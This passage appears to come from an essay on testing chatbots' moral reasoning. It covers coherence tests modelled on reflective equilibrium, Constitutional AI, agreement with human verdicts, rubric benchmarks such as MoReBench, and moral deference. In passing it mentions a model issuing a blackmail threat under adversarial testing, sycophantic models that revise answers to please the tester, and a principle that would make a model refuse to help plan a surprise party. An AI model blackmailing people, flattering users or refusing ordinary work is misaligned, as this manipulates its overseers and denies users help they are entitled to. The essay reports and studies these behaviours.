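3. Write matched cases that each differ from the original in one respect. Work out what the principle implies for each, then ask for the model's verdicts without mentioning the principle.
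4. Record every conflict between two verdicts, or between a verdict and the principle.
5. Show the model the conflicts and ask for a revision. It can change a verdict, change the principle, or point to a relevant difference between the cases.
6. Test the revised position on fresh cases.

The repetition in the first step matters because chance alone can produce conflicts. Suppose a model favours keeping the promise 90% of the time in each of two matched cases. If the tester asks about each case once, the answers will differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), even though the model leans the same way in both. Twenty such pairs would produce between three and four false conflicts on average. If the tester instead takes the majority of eleven replies to each case, chance would make the verdicts differ in fewer than one pair in a thousand. When the replies split nearly evenly, the tester should report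 the split instead of a majority verdict, which would hide it.

This example illustrates the later steps. Suppose the tester asks about the laptop in twenty new conversations, and in nineteen of them the model says to keep the promise. When she asks for its principle, it replies that people should keep their promises unless doing so would cause serious harm. She then changes one detail, making the first buyer a stranger who answered an advertisement, and the model says the seller may take the better offer. She points out that its principle makes no exception for strangers, and asks what it would change. It answers that the family tie was what mattered, since a deal with a relative is binding but an informal deal with a stranger isn't until money changes hands.

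This removes the conflict, but it could easily be another justification made up for the occasion, so the tester tries a case written beforehand. In this case, the stranger has turned down another laptop because the seller promised her this one. The model's answer is now that the seller must honour the deal, although the stranger isn't a relative and hasn't paid anything. Some prompting produces the suggestion that what matters is whether the other person has relied on the promise.

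That principle is better because it explains both verdicts about strangers and fits the theory that promises exist to let people plan. But it also implies, awkwardly, that the seller is free to take the $300 if the uncle has made no plans and is still looking at other laptops. The model can accept this and qualify its original verdict, or insist that the seller still owes the uncle the laptop, in which case promising involves more than reliance.

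A sycophantic model will revise whatever the tester seems to dislike, so its revisions will reflect her views instead of its own. She can check for this by telling the model that two compatible verdicts conflict and seeing whether it gives way. She should also repeat the fresh cases in new conversations, because a model usually doesn't carry a revision from one conversation into the next. It may abandon a bad principle at her prompting and still offer it to the next person who asks.

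*Incoherent by Design?* (2026) puts part of this procedure into practice. It asks models, including versions of GPT, Mistral and Llama, to apply one school of moral thought to closely related scenarios. It then converts their replies into structured logical statements, which makes conflicts easier to find, and reports that the models contradicted their own earlier outputs. Fixing the school of thought is a sensible precaution, since otherwise a model might reason as a utilitarian about one case and appeal to rights in the next. The conversion is riskier because it can create conflicts that were not in the replies, for example by turning "this is usually wrong" into "this is wrong".

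### Where incoherence comes from, and an attempt to repair it

A system that learns from many people's writing may become incoherent even if each person is consistent. Gregor Betz, who helped develop the formal model of reflective equilibrium, studied this problem with Kyle Richardson in *Judgment Aggregation, Discursive Dilemma and Reflective Equilibrium* (2022). They trained language models on texts by simulated authors, each of whom had consistent beliefs. The models still ended up with inconsistent beliefs because they learned each sentence separately, believing it roughly in proportion to how often the simulated authors asserted it.

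Three authors are enough to show how this can happen. Suppose they disagree about the laptop:

| | The deal was a binding promise | If it was, he must sell to his uncle | He must sell to his uncle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Author 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Author 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every author in a group can be consistent even though most of them accept one premise, most accept a second, and most reject the conclusion that follows from the two. Theorists of collective decision-making call this a discursive dilemma. A model that learns each sentence by its frequency in the group's writing will be inconsistent in the same way, and training it on more text from the same authors won't fix this.

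Betz and Richardson's remedy was self-training inspired by reflective equilibrium, in which the model improves its beliefs by learning from its own output. This reduced the inconsistency and let the model settle into a better set of beliefs. Because the texts were artificial, the experiment shows one way incoherence can arise and be reduced, and real chatbots may have other problems too. A model can also become consistent in more than one way. In the table's example, it could accept that the seller must sell to his uncle or give up either premise, and logic doesn't determine which is best.

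### Training from a written constitution

Brophy argues that developers are already doing something like wide reflective equilibrium, mostly without realising it. His main example is Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic that starts with a written list of principles. The model first drafts answers, criticises them in the light of the principles and rewrites them, and developers train it on the results. A model then grades answers by the same principles, as in Anthropic's work on relationship advice. Brophy matches the parts of this process, and of AI training more generally, to the parts of the philosophical method:

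| Reflective equilibrium | Counterpart in training, according to Brophy |
|---|---|
| Initial judgments | The raw text from which the model first learns, including its prejudices and contradictions |
| Considered judgments | People's rankings of answers, and hand-picked examples of good ones |
| Principles | The constitution, the goals developers reward, and the trained model's own tendencies |
| Background theories | Ethical theory, law and science, but also the constitution and other instructions |
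| Mutual adjustment | Repeated rounds of criticism, revision and retraining |

Adversarial testing can also check a model's coherence. The blackmail threat works like a counterexample in philosophy because it reveals a conflict between the model's supposed principles and what it does under pressure.

Some of these matches are loose. People who rank answers for a developer may be hurried or badly informed, so their rankings are not considered judgments just because they come after the raw text. More seriously, the constitution appears both as a set of principles and as a background theory. Background theories are supposed to test the principles, so Daniels wanted them to have independent support, which a document can't give itself. Brophy sees at least part of this problem, noting that a constitution reaches the model only as a set of instructions from its designers.

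Brophy's main complaint about Constitutional AI is that it uses principles to correct a model's answers but does not use the answers to correct the principles. For example, if a constitution forbids helping anyone deceive another person, training on it pushes the model towards refusing to help a user plan a surprise party. A person seeking reflective equilibrium would probably conclude that the principle was too broad and change it.

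Brophy therefore proposes a running score of how well a model's judgments, its principles and relevant theories fit together. If the score stayed bad, people would review the constitution. He admits that the score could oversimplify the theories it draws on. It would also need weights, and the formal model of reflective equilibrium shows that the choice of weights can determine whether a judgment or a principle is kept.

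Brophy wrote in May 2025. The constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026 partly meets his complaint, because it is a long essay in which Anthropic gives reasons for most of what it asks. Anthropic asks Claude to adjust principles and intuitions in light of each other, and hopes Claude will reach a kind of reflective equilibrium in which it endorses the document's core values. Anthropic wants to hear about any disagreement that remains after reflection, collects comments on the document from its models, and says it may change its approach in response. It also admits that Claude's endorsement is not strong evidence that the document is right, since training on the document helps produce the endorsement.

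However, the constitution contains a few absolute prohibitions, including one on helping to create weapons that could cause mass casualties, and Claude is supposed to respect them even when an argument for crossing the line seems compelling. More generally, Claude should treat a conclusion that seriously conflicts with values most people share as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong. Rawls also had fixed points, but he treated them as provisional, and the person who held them could give them up, whereas only Anthropic can give up the ones set for Claude. Cases can now lead to changes in the principles, but Anthropic has to make those changes.

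Developers have good reason to fix certain principles in a model. A model that anyone can argue out of a prohibition is dangerous, and developers can't yet reliably distinguish a moral discovery from a clever mistake. But because these principles are fixed, the model's agreement with them is no evidence that they are right.

### Whose equilibrium?

Testing a machine for reflective equilibrium can mean different things, depending on whose equilibrium is meant. The simplest reading is that it is the model's. The tester checks whether the model's verdicts and stated principles agree after revision, without having to assume that the model believes any of them. Even on this reading, Brophy cautiously calls the model's equilibrium a "functional simulation" and says that its designers do the genuine reflecting.

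It could also belong to the person asking the questions. She may have thought that promises to relatives are special until she read in the model's answer that what matters is whether the other person has relied on the promise. If she then changes her mind, she has used the answer in her own reflection. The model need not be coherent to be useful to her, since even an erratic adviser can make an excellent suggestion. But she is relying on the argument, and she isn't deferring to the machine if she can see for herself why the argument works.

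Finally, people and the model might revise their views together until they agree, which is roughly what Anthropic hopes for. But agreement is very easy to reach when one side has trained the other, or when the model tends to give users what they want. It would be more convincing if there were a record of where the model had disagreed, which side changed its view, and why.

A coherence test directly measures only how well a model's own moral principles and its judgments about cases fit together. Treating a high score as a sign of good values also assumes that the model started from decent judgments, because cruel judgments can be perfectly coherent too. The test is therefore of limited use to someone deciding whether to follow a model's advice.

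### Can inconsistency be justified?

Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent*, raise a different objection to the view. They distinguish six notions of moral consistency and argue that violating each one is sometimes justified and even desirable. They want models to treat consistency as a norm that can be departed from for recognisable moral or contextual reasons, provided the model makes those reasons transparent. In their view, benchmarks that treat consistency as an unqualified good are misguided and possibly counterproductive. Itamar Pres, one of the four authors, is also a lead author of the paper that calls for optimising self-consistency, which suggests that the two positions are closer than their titles imply.

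Some cases fit the objection. If two charities are equally good, a chatbot that always names the same one will send every donor there, so it would do better to vary its answer. A chatbot should also contradict what it said last week if it has since found a better argument for a different answer. Sometimes a principle and a verdict both seem right although nobody can see how to reconcile them, and someone who drops one just to be consistent may be rejecting something true.

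A study publicised by Harvard's Ash Center adds to the suspicion that steady answers can mislead. The researchers gave four AI models tragic trade-offs, such as one between worker safety and environmental protection. The models described these choices as difficult, but in nearly 87% of trials all four picked the same option, consistently favouring worker safety. In earlier research, people who were truly undecided chose roughly at random. The researchers concluded that the models expressed anguish over choices that a hidden ranking of values had largely settled.

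That result shows that a model can give uniform answers without weighing anything, but it doesn't count against testing for coherence. Always putting worker safety first may be a good policy, and choosing at random is hardly a better sign of deliberation. The problem seems to be that the models call a choice agonising yet make it the same way nearly every time. A test that compared their choices with their descriptions of those choices would detect this mismatch.

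A defender of coherence can answer most of the other cases similarly. Coherence in Lazar's sense does not require a model to keep its past verdicts. A model that varies its answer between two equal charities is following a stable principle about equal options, and one that changes its mind because of a better argument is doing what reflective equilibrium requires. The objection is much stronger against benchmarks that count every changed answer as an error. Their designers should ask the model for a relevant difference before they record a failure.

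Relying on transparency is also a problem because a model can give a recognisable moral reason for almost any inconsistency. To find out whether the reason is genuine, someone has to check whether the model applies it in other cases where it should matter. The proposal of Stenseke and colleagues therefore needs something like a coherence test.

A principle and a verdict that the model hasn't reconciled are harder to deal with. A defender of the coherence test can let the model keep both for now, as long as it reports the conflict and lowers its confidence in each. But she then has to treat coherence as an aim of moral inquiry, and can't fail a model merely for falling short of it.

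Queloz (2025) raises a deeper doubt about whether ethics is systematic enough for coherence to be a good guide. He starts with an optimistic remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that there is a "relatively simple web of truth" into which lies do not fit. If so, a model might get from flawed training data to the truth by looking for claims that fit together. Queloz questions whether this would work for values. Honesty and kindness may both matter and still conflict, with no simple principle to settle every case. A very coherent moral outlook might then be coherent because it leaves one of them out. People would therefore have to rely more on their own judgment.

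This should make testers cautious about how much they reward simple principles. Even if Queloz is right, a chatbot shouldn't tell the seller and his uncle opposite things for no reason. But when it has to revise something, the revision that leaves the simplest principles may not be the best one.

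## The views that answers should be tested against human verdicts or for reasonable argument

A chatbot that always advised people to cheat their relatives could pass a coherence test. To catch it, a tester has to compare its answers with something outside the model. One option is to compare them with what people think about the same cases. Another is to ask whether the chatbot argued well for its answer, and whether a reasonable person could hold that answer.

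### Matching human verdicts

The case for using human verdicts is that people's judgments of right and wrong are the only moral data we have. A tester can check a chatbot's chemistry in a laboratory, but no instrument measures whether the seller should keep his promise to his uncle. Reflective equilibrium also starts from people's judgments. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, want researchers to depend less on human comparisons. But they accept that there is good reason to trust human judgment as a stand-in for the truth, because most people reason competently about morality in clear cases.

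Most researchers have tested models this way. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers on language models' moral abilities, published between 2020 and 2025. In 52 of them, researchers compared the model's verdicts with a reference answer from crowd workers, experts or some other source. Researchers assessed consistency in 28 papers and the reasonableness of verdicts in only 10 (some papers used more than one measure). Even 10 may be too high, since Snoswell and colleagues later describe the question of whether verdicts fall within an acceptable range as "still untouched".

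Agreement with human verdicts is a good test in easy cases. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), Scherrer, Shi and colleagues gave 28 models 687 clear scenarios, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and 680 ambiguous ones, such as whether to tell a white lie. Most models chose the commonsense action in the clear scenarios and expressed uncertainty in the ambiguous ones. We don't need a theory of ethics to see that a model is wrong if it recommends not stopping for the pedestrian. But the ambiguous scenarios have no commonsense answer for a model to match.

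Small details of the test can also change how much a model seems to agree with people. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as trivial as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments do not stand. The choice of statistic matters too, because a model that rates every action two points more harshly than people do will correlate perfectly with them but never give the same rating. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, cite work by Matthew Grizzard and colleagues that went beyond correlation and found only weak agreement between ChatGPT and people.

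The tester also has to decide whose verdicts to use. Suppose 60% of a crowd thinks the seller should keep his promise. If the tester marks that answer as correct, a model can get full marks for an answer that 40% of the crowd rejects. Snoswell and colleagues add that different ways of combining people's judgments give different results, and that there is no neutral way to choose among them. The combined verdicts may also contradict each other, as in the discursive dilemma.

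Using experts does not solve this. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned medical ethics from a professional ethicist. For each case, the ethicist rated how the possible responses bore on four duties, including respect for the patient's autonomy, and picked the right response. The program then worked out a rule that explained all of her verdicts. Ethicists disagree about cases, principles and whole frameworks, but the program needed one answer per case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. At most, it could predict what its own trainer would say.

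The most serious problem with the agreement test is that people can share the same mistakes. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, compare the test to judging a mathematician by how well he predicts other people's answers. A perfect predictor would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller. In mathematics, someone can prove that most people are wrong, but ethics has no such proofs. Testers in a slave-owning society who graded a model against their neighbours' verdicts would have marked it down for objecting to slavery.

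Human verdicts are also getting harder to collect. Researchers usually buy them through online survey platforms, where some participants now use chatbots to answer. Researchers who mean to compare a chatbot's answers with the public's may therefore be comparing them with another chatbot's. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues cite estimates that between 30% and 90% of responses may be compromised, and one study in which language models were involved in up to 45% of submissions.

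### Rating the advice instead of the verdict

One variant of this approach is to show people moral advice and ask them how good it is. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked a representative sample of 299 US adults to rate moral evaluations without telling them that GPT-4 had written some. Participants rated GPT-4's evaluations above the human ones, which were written by undergraduates, but the study used only ten pairs of answers. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference to the model's writing style.

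Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared GPT-4o's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a New York University philosopher who answers readers' dilemmas in the New York Times column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 participants rated advice from both on 50 dilemmas. Participants rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, with no significant difference in nuance. In the team's other study, people also preferred a GPT model's moral explanations to those of ordinary participants and agreed with its assessments more often, although The Decoder describes the differences as small.

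Scientific American quotes the preprint's claim that language models had "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". The published title refers to *perceived* expertise, which is much closer to what the study measured. With 900 raters, even a slight average preference can be statistically reliable, so we can't infer from the sample size how large the advantage was.

A rating records how advice strikes a reader. It would be good evidence of quality if readers could reliably recognise the better moral argument, but people who could do that would have less need of an ethicist. GPT-4o also had an unusual advantage over Appiah, who writes for newspaper readers, because its developers had trained it on people's ratings of its answers.

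Researchers can at least reduce the effect of style. In a pilot for *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, they gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate before asking for its advice on 20 dilemmas from the column. They then asked participants with experience of ethical decision-making whose advice was more useful. But useful advice can still be wrong. A reply might help the seller back out without upsetting his uncle even though he ought not to back out.

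### Why reasonableness might be a better target

Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that people in a free society can reason carefully, in good faith, and still disagree about moral questions. Snoswell and colleagues conclude that most moral problems above a certain level of complexity have no answer that a tester can simply mark as correct. They propose asking machines to be reasonable, which is what people in a diverse society ask of each other. They acknowledge that Rawls had a narrower idea of the reasonable and applied it only to politics.

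On their account, a reasonable adviser reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, can justify them with adequate reasons, treats morally similar situations alike, and makes only reasonable mistakes. A chatbot could reasonably tell the seller to honour the deal, or perhaps to explain the new offer to his uncle and ask to be released. Advising him to tell his uncle that the laptop has broken and then sell it online would be outside the range. Overestimating how much the uncle would mind is a reasonable mistake, but thinking that promises lapse at weekends is not.

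The standard is meant to support cooperation. If a chatbot gives reasons and applies them consistently in similar cases, people can predict what it will do and plan around its likely errors. Snoswell and colleagues also draw on Scanlon's idea that justifying ourselves to people who disagree with us is a way of respecting them.

They suggest testing an argument by breaking it into steps. The chatbot has to identify the relevant features of the situation, connect them to reasons, and reach a sensible conclusion that follows from those reasons. In the laptop case, it should identify that the uncle may have stopped looking for another computer, explain that this matters because people rely on promises, and weigh it against whatever the seller needs the extra $100 for. A chatbot can fail at any of these steps and still give the popular verdict.

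### Scoring arguments with a rubric

The largest attempt to grade moral arguments in this way is *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a set of 1,000 moral dilemmas. The researchers recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy to write a rubric for each dilemma, listing what good reasoning should include or avoid. A second expert reviewed each rubric. The rubrics contain 23,018 criteria, weighted from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important).

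A rubric for the laptop dilemma might give +3 for considering whether the uncle has relied on the deal, +1 for suggesting that the seller talk to him, and −3 for recommending a lie. An answer that discusses the uncle's reliance and does not recommend a lie, but does not suggest a conversation, earns 6 of the 7 available points, or 86%, because avoiding the lie counts for 3 points. Another language model decides whether an answer meets each criterion. The researchers chose an open model from OpenAI because it matched human graders nearly as well as the best judge they tried, at about an eightieth of the cost.

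They mainly graded "thinking traces", the working a model produces before its final answer. On average, the traces of 14 models satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those about logically integrating different moral considerations. (The paper's prose gives lower averages than its table, without explaining the difference.) A version of Alibaba's Qwen3 did best on the logical criteria, satisfying 65%. Scores were almost unrelated to models' performance on tests of mathematics, coding or general knowledge.

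In most model families, the largest model did not score highest. The researchers suspect that smaller models spell out more of their reasoning and so meet more criteria. After they corrected for length, the largest model came first in four of the five families. When a rubric counts considerations, an adviser can score higher by mentioning everything, which isn't always what a person with a dilemma needs.

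Zhu and Lazar think the low scores are due more to the test than to the models. Strong models' final answers meet only around 60–75% of the human criteria, but the philosophers who wrote those criteria had been asked to list every consideration, and the models had not. Zhu and Lazar therefore had models write their own rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas, as the philosophers had. Rubrics by three leading models captured between 83.6% and 89.0% of the content of the human ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, compared with 70.9% for its ordinary answers to the same dilemmas.

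The models' rubrics also contained many criteria that the philosophers had left out. On a set of cases chosen to favour the humans, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 criteria that only the models had and 2,542 that only the humans had. The largest group of the models' extra criteria concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting the dilemma in a balanced way. Zhu and Lazar accept that a philosopher could deny that these are moral considerations.

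Finally, Zhu and Lazar checked the human criteria against *MoReBench*'s own instructions, which tell experts to write criteria that most good answers would meet. GPT-5.4 flagged 44% of the criteria as too specific and rewrote them, and a Gemini model reviewed the changes. When they regraded the original answers with the new rubrics, the average score across 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. This result is separate from the 89.0% for Claude's rubric.

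A further result in *MoReBench* supports their suspicion that the original rubrics were too strict. To check the rubrics, the researchers had experts write high-quality arguments of about 500 words for 30 of the dilemmas. These averaged only 0.53 out of 1. If expert arguments score this low, a middling score is weak evidence that a model reasons badly.

It is less clear that the new scores show the models reasoning well. After the rewrite, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model from Google, scored 89.0, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2. Zhu and Lazar take such results to mean that even small models can organise moral considerations well. Another explanation is that the new rubrics are so general that nearly any sensible answer passes. As Zhu and Lazar admit, their method also doesn't test whether a model's recommendation follows from its reasoning, which is what the seller most needs to know.

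### Noticing what matters

People who write test dilemmas usually pick out the moral features in advance. They cut the irrelevant details and describe the rest with words such as "steal" and "lie". Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and grading it on the last 1%. A real user might mention a promise to his uncle halfway through a long message about battery life and postage.

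In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov and colleagues tested whether models could identify on their own what matters morally in a case. For 12 vignettes from existing research, six models and a group of lay people listed the morally relevant features, weighed them, gave reasons, reached a conclusion and said what else they would want to know. Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers. The researchers repeated the experiment with 12 new cases, 586 assessors and an additional group of professional philosophers. They removed morally loaded language from the new cases and hid the relevant features among irrelevant details.

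They used the comparisons to estimate a score, β, for each model relative to the lay answers. The chance that an assessor prefers the model's answer is 1/(1 + e^(−β)), so a β of zero means an even chance. On picking out relevant features, the estimates convert to these percentages:

| Model | Preferred to the lay answer, existing vignettes | Preferred to the lay answer, new cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
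| OpenAI o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Four models did better than the lay people on the familiar vignettes, but none did on the new cases, and three did worse. The models may have seen the familiar vignettes in training, so irrelevant detail might not explain the whole change. The lay answers were also a fairly high standard, because the researchers picked the best one for each vignette but used each model's first attempt. They did not control for writing style, which could have affected the ratings in either direction.

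The philosophers did no better than the lay people on any measure. Perhaps training in philosophy doesn't help with everyday cases, or perhaps lay assessors can't see when it does. Either explanation is a problem for someone who wants to grade machines against expert verdicts or have the public rate the machines' advice.

The 2026 follow-up, *A Scalable Approach*, reached a much more optimistic conclusion with newer models and a different test. Kilov and colleagues generated 1,000 cases and asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of each. They then added distractions, such as an emotional story before the case, irrelevant details within it, or an unrelated earlier conversation. A model that notices what matters should list much the same features with or without the distraction, so the test needs no answer key.

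A program compared the lists by turning each into a set of numbers and scoring their similarity, with scores close to 1 for lists with similar meanings. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed. But the average similarity between a model's lists for the clean and distracted cases was between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with about 0.61 for lists about unrelated cases. A tiny, much weaker model often scored around 0.61 or below, so the measure can detect at least some failures.

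This is encouraging, but it does not overturn the earlier result. The 2025 assessors judged whether a model's list was better than a person's, while the 2026 test measures only whether the list stays the same. As Kilov and colleagues say, a model that gave the same generic list for every case would look perfectly stable. The new cases may also have been easier. The researchers favoured cases that scored highest on a dictionary of moral words, whereas in 2025 they had removed morally loaded language.

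The similarity score could also miss an important omission. Suppose a model lists eight features of the laptop case, and a distraction then makes it omit the fact that the uncle has relied on the promise. If the other seven features reappear in slightly different words and score 0.9 each, and the missing one scores 0.6 against its nearest neighbour, the average is 0.86. That equals the best result in the study, even though the new list leaves out what may be the most important fact in the case.

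### A good argument for either side

A weakness of the reasonableness standard is that a fluent writer can satisfy much of it while defending almost anything. *MoReBench* reports that a second group of experts argued for the opposite conclusions in the same 30 dilemmas. Their arguments scored 0.55, against 0.53 for the first group, and the difference was not statistically significant. *MoReBench* counts this as a success because the rubrics were not meant to favour a side. That is right for a true dilemma, but if one side is mistaken, a rubric that scores both sides equally won't reveal it.

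Chatbots are very good at producing this kind of argument. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* describes an early version of ChatGPT that argued sometimes for and sometimes against sacrificing one person to save five, depending on how the researchers worded the question. Its arguments were well phrased, but a strict grader might have failed them for being shallow. Newer models write better arguments.

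Snoswell and colleagues want justifications to be genuine as well as persuasive, meaning that the verdict is actually based on the stated reasons. None of the 69 papers in their survey tested this. Their requirement that an adviser treat similar cases alike would expose some invented reasons, but checking it requires a coherence test. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) also proposes to measure moral competence by structural conditions, without a human baseline and before anyone decides which values a model should have. Such a test avoids copying people's mistakes but, like a coherence test, can't rule out terrible values.

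Somebody also has to decide which verdicts are reasonable. If the public decides, the reasonable verdicts will include any errors the public shares, which for much of history would have included accepting slavery. A tester who decides for herself is again grading the model by her own moral views. This problem is smaller than for agreement tests, because people who disagree about the best answer can often agree on which answers are unacceptable. For example, people who would keep the promise to the uncle and people who would ask him to release them from it can agree that lying to him is unacceptable.

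This makes reasonableness a good standard for deciding which chatbots are fit to give advice, but it is much less helpful to the seller once he has the advice. If honouring the deal and asking to be released are both reasonable, he has no reason to prefer the one his chatbot recommended just because the chatbot passed the test.

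## The case for deferring to a reliable machine

Honouring the deal and asking to be released from it may both be reasonable, but the seller would still have a reason to prefer his chatbot's answer if the chatbot got questions like this right more often than he did. Defenders of moral deference give this reason a lot of weight because our moral mistakes mostly harm other people.

### The duty to avoid moral risk

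David Enoch (2014), in *A defense of moral deference*, argues that people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong, at least when other things are equal. Someone who relies on her own view when she could consult a source less likely to be mistaken exposes others to an avoidable risk. Enoch concludes that deferring to a moral expert is sometimes admirable and sometimes morally required.

Suppose she faces 100 choices about whether to keep an inconvenient promise. She would get 30 of them wrong, and the source would get 10 wrong. If she always follows her own judgment, she will act wrongly 20 more times than if she always follows the source.

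This is a net figure. If each choice has only two options and her mistakes are unrelated to the source's, the 100 choices divide up like this:

| | Source right | Source wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She is right | 63 | 7 |
| She is wrong | 27 | 3 |

Deferring prevents 27 wrongs but leads her into 7 that she would have avoided by thinking for herself. The people she wrongs in those 7 cases can fairly complain that her own judgment would have spared them. A defender of deference can reply that she could not have known which 7 cases they would be, and that 27 other people would have had a similar complaint if she had trusted herself.

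The calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious. If the source's mistakes are on average more than three times as bad as hers, its 10 mistakes do more harm than her 30, and she should rely on her own judgment. That could be true of a chatbot that gives good advice about everyday promises but occasionally recommends something monstrous.

A source that is more reliable on average can also be less reliable on some kinds of cases, and she should judge those herself. Suppose 20 of the 100 promises are to her family, and she gets 2 of these wrong while the source gets 8 wrong. On the other 80, she gets 28 wrong and the source gets 2 wrong. The totals are still 30 and 10, so following the source everywhere is better than never following it. But if she follows it only outside the family, she makes 4 mistakes.

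Enoch agrees with the critics that there is something fishy about moral deference. In the abstract of his manuscript *Moral Deference*, he traces this to the emotions that often accompany moral judgments. These emotions respond, roughly, to what makes an act right or wrong, not to the bare fact that it is. A seller who sees that his uncle was counting on the laptop can feel bad about letting him down. If he knows only that his chatbot advised against the sale, he has nothing so definite to feel bad about. Enoch thinks people are uneasy about all opaque moral evidence, meaning evidence that indicates something is wrong without revealing why.

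If Enoch is right, a person who defers may lack something valuable, but that doesn't entitle him to take a bigger risk of wronging his uncle. Even Howell, who imagined the moral app to show what is odd about deference, thinks that perhaps people should almost always defer when they can't learn a moral fact for themselves without substantial sacrifice. Otherwise, he thinks, they are apt to do something impermissible. A person who has five minutes to decide is often in that position.

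### Ordinary moral advice

Moral deference seems less strange given how often people do it. *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) describes a couple whose families have both offered money for their wedding. They wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer family for more, so they ask a friend whose judgment they trust. They may already know that family would happily pay, in which case their question is purely moral. There seems to be nothing wrong with taking their friend's word for the answer.

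One of Sliwa's two main reasons for relying on advice like this is bias. The couple will have to cover whatever their parents don't, so it suits them to think that asking for more is fair. Knowing about the bias may not be enough to correct it, because they can't tell how much it has affected their thinking and might overcompensate.

The other reason is that some people are better at particular moral distinctions. Sliwa compares applying a concept such as fairness to reading an X-ray, which takes practice. A student from a minority group may be better than her white classmates at telling whether a joke is racist or merely distasteful, even though they all agree that racism is wrong. The classmates could reasonably defer to her, and doing so might help them get better at telling the difference themselves.

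Thinking the question over again after hearing the advice does not always help. If bias distorted the couple's first attempt, it can distort the second too, and they may talk themselves out of good advice they didn't want to hear. Sliwa thinks moral advice is so useful because it lets people stop deliberating.

These reasons apply less clearly to chatbots. A chatbot has no stake in the laptop sale, so it seems well placed to correct the seller's bias, but a sycophantic one may repeat that bias back to him as if it were independent advice. Models have also learned from far more written moral disputes than anyone could read, but it is unclear whether this gives them the kind of skill that Sliwa thinks people gain from experience.

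Some examples of deference are much more disturbing than the wedding. In one, a man sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether he should save the child, since it would ruin his new suit. Something is clearly wrong with him. Sliwa thinks the problem is that he doesn't already know the answer, and that he is right to ask, just as a severely colour-blind person is right to ask others about colours. McGrath and others have argued that he deserves less credit for a rescue if he doesn't understand why it is right. Sliwa replies that his ignorance is to blame for that, since without the phone call he would still be ignorant and might let the child drown. Someone who turned down reliable advice to earn more moral credit would be especially blameworthy.

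Sliwa's defence does not extend to controversial questions. In another of her examples, a woman who is unsure about eating meat asks a friend and believes the friend's answer that it is wrong. Many thoughtful people would have told her the opposite, so even a friend who is generally reliable may not be reliable about this. Similarly, the owner of a painting that might be a Monet can't settle the matter by believing one expert when experts are divided. This rules out deferring to a chatbot on many of the questions people find hardest, unless there is evidence that it does better than human experts on the disputed question itself.

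Sliwa does not want people to accept whatever a reliable source tells them. If a trusted doctor recommends a spoonful of cyanide for a headache, the patient should weigh this advice against what she knows about cyanide.

### Preemption

Some philosophers think people should treat an authority's word as more than one piece of evidence among others. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a legitimate political authority's instructions preempt, or replace, a person's own reasons. The point of such an authority is that people more often do what they have reason to do when they follow it than when they decide for themselves. Raz later made a similar claim about expert advice.

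Linda Zagzebski developed this into a theory of belief in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. She argues that people can't avoid trusting their own faculties, and that consistency then commits them to trusting other people, some of whom meet the conditions for being an authority. She applies the theory to morality, and thinks that believing on authority is part of governing oneself conscientiously and does not conflict with autonomy. According to *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), which criticises her position, her view requires a person who realises that an authority believes something to adopt the belief, and to let the fact that the authority holds it replace all her previous reasons on the question.

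An authority doesn't have to be a person. According to a review of *Epistemic Authority* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Zagzebski also allows an object, or even a strategy, to "stand in for" someone who is trying to find the truth. A chatbot could therefore qualify as an authority even if it has no beliefs.

The argument for preemption depends on what happens when a person disagrees with a better judge. In the table above, she and the source disagree in 34 cases. The source is right in 27 of them and she is right in 7, so the odds are nearly four to one that she is wrong when she overrides it. If she followed her own view in 10 of these cases, chosen at random, she could expect to be right in about 2 and wrong in about 8, and her total would rise from 10 mistakes to about 16. If she followed her own view in all 34, she would be back to 30 mistakes.

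She would override the source when she felt sure it was wrong, not at random. This helps only if her confidence is a good guide to the source's mistakes. Suppose the advice strikes her as outrageous in 10 of the 34 disagreements, and the source is wrong in 6 of those. If she overrides it in all 10, she corrects 6 mistakes and adds 4, which lowers her total from 10 to 8. But if the source is wrong in only 4 of the 10, her total rises to 12.

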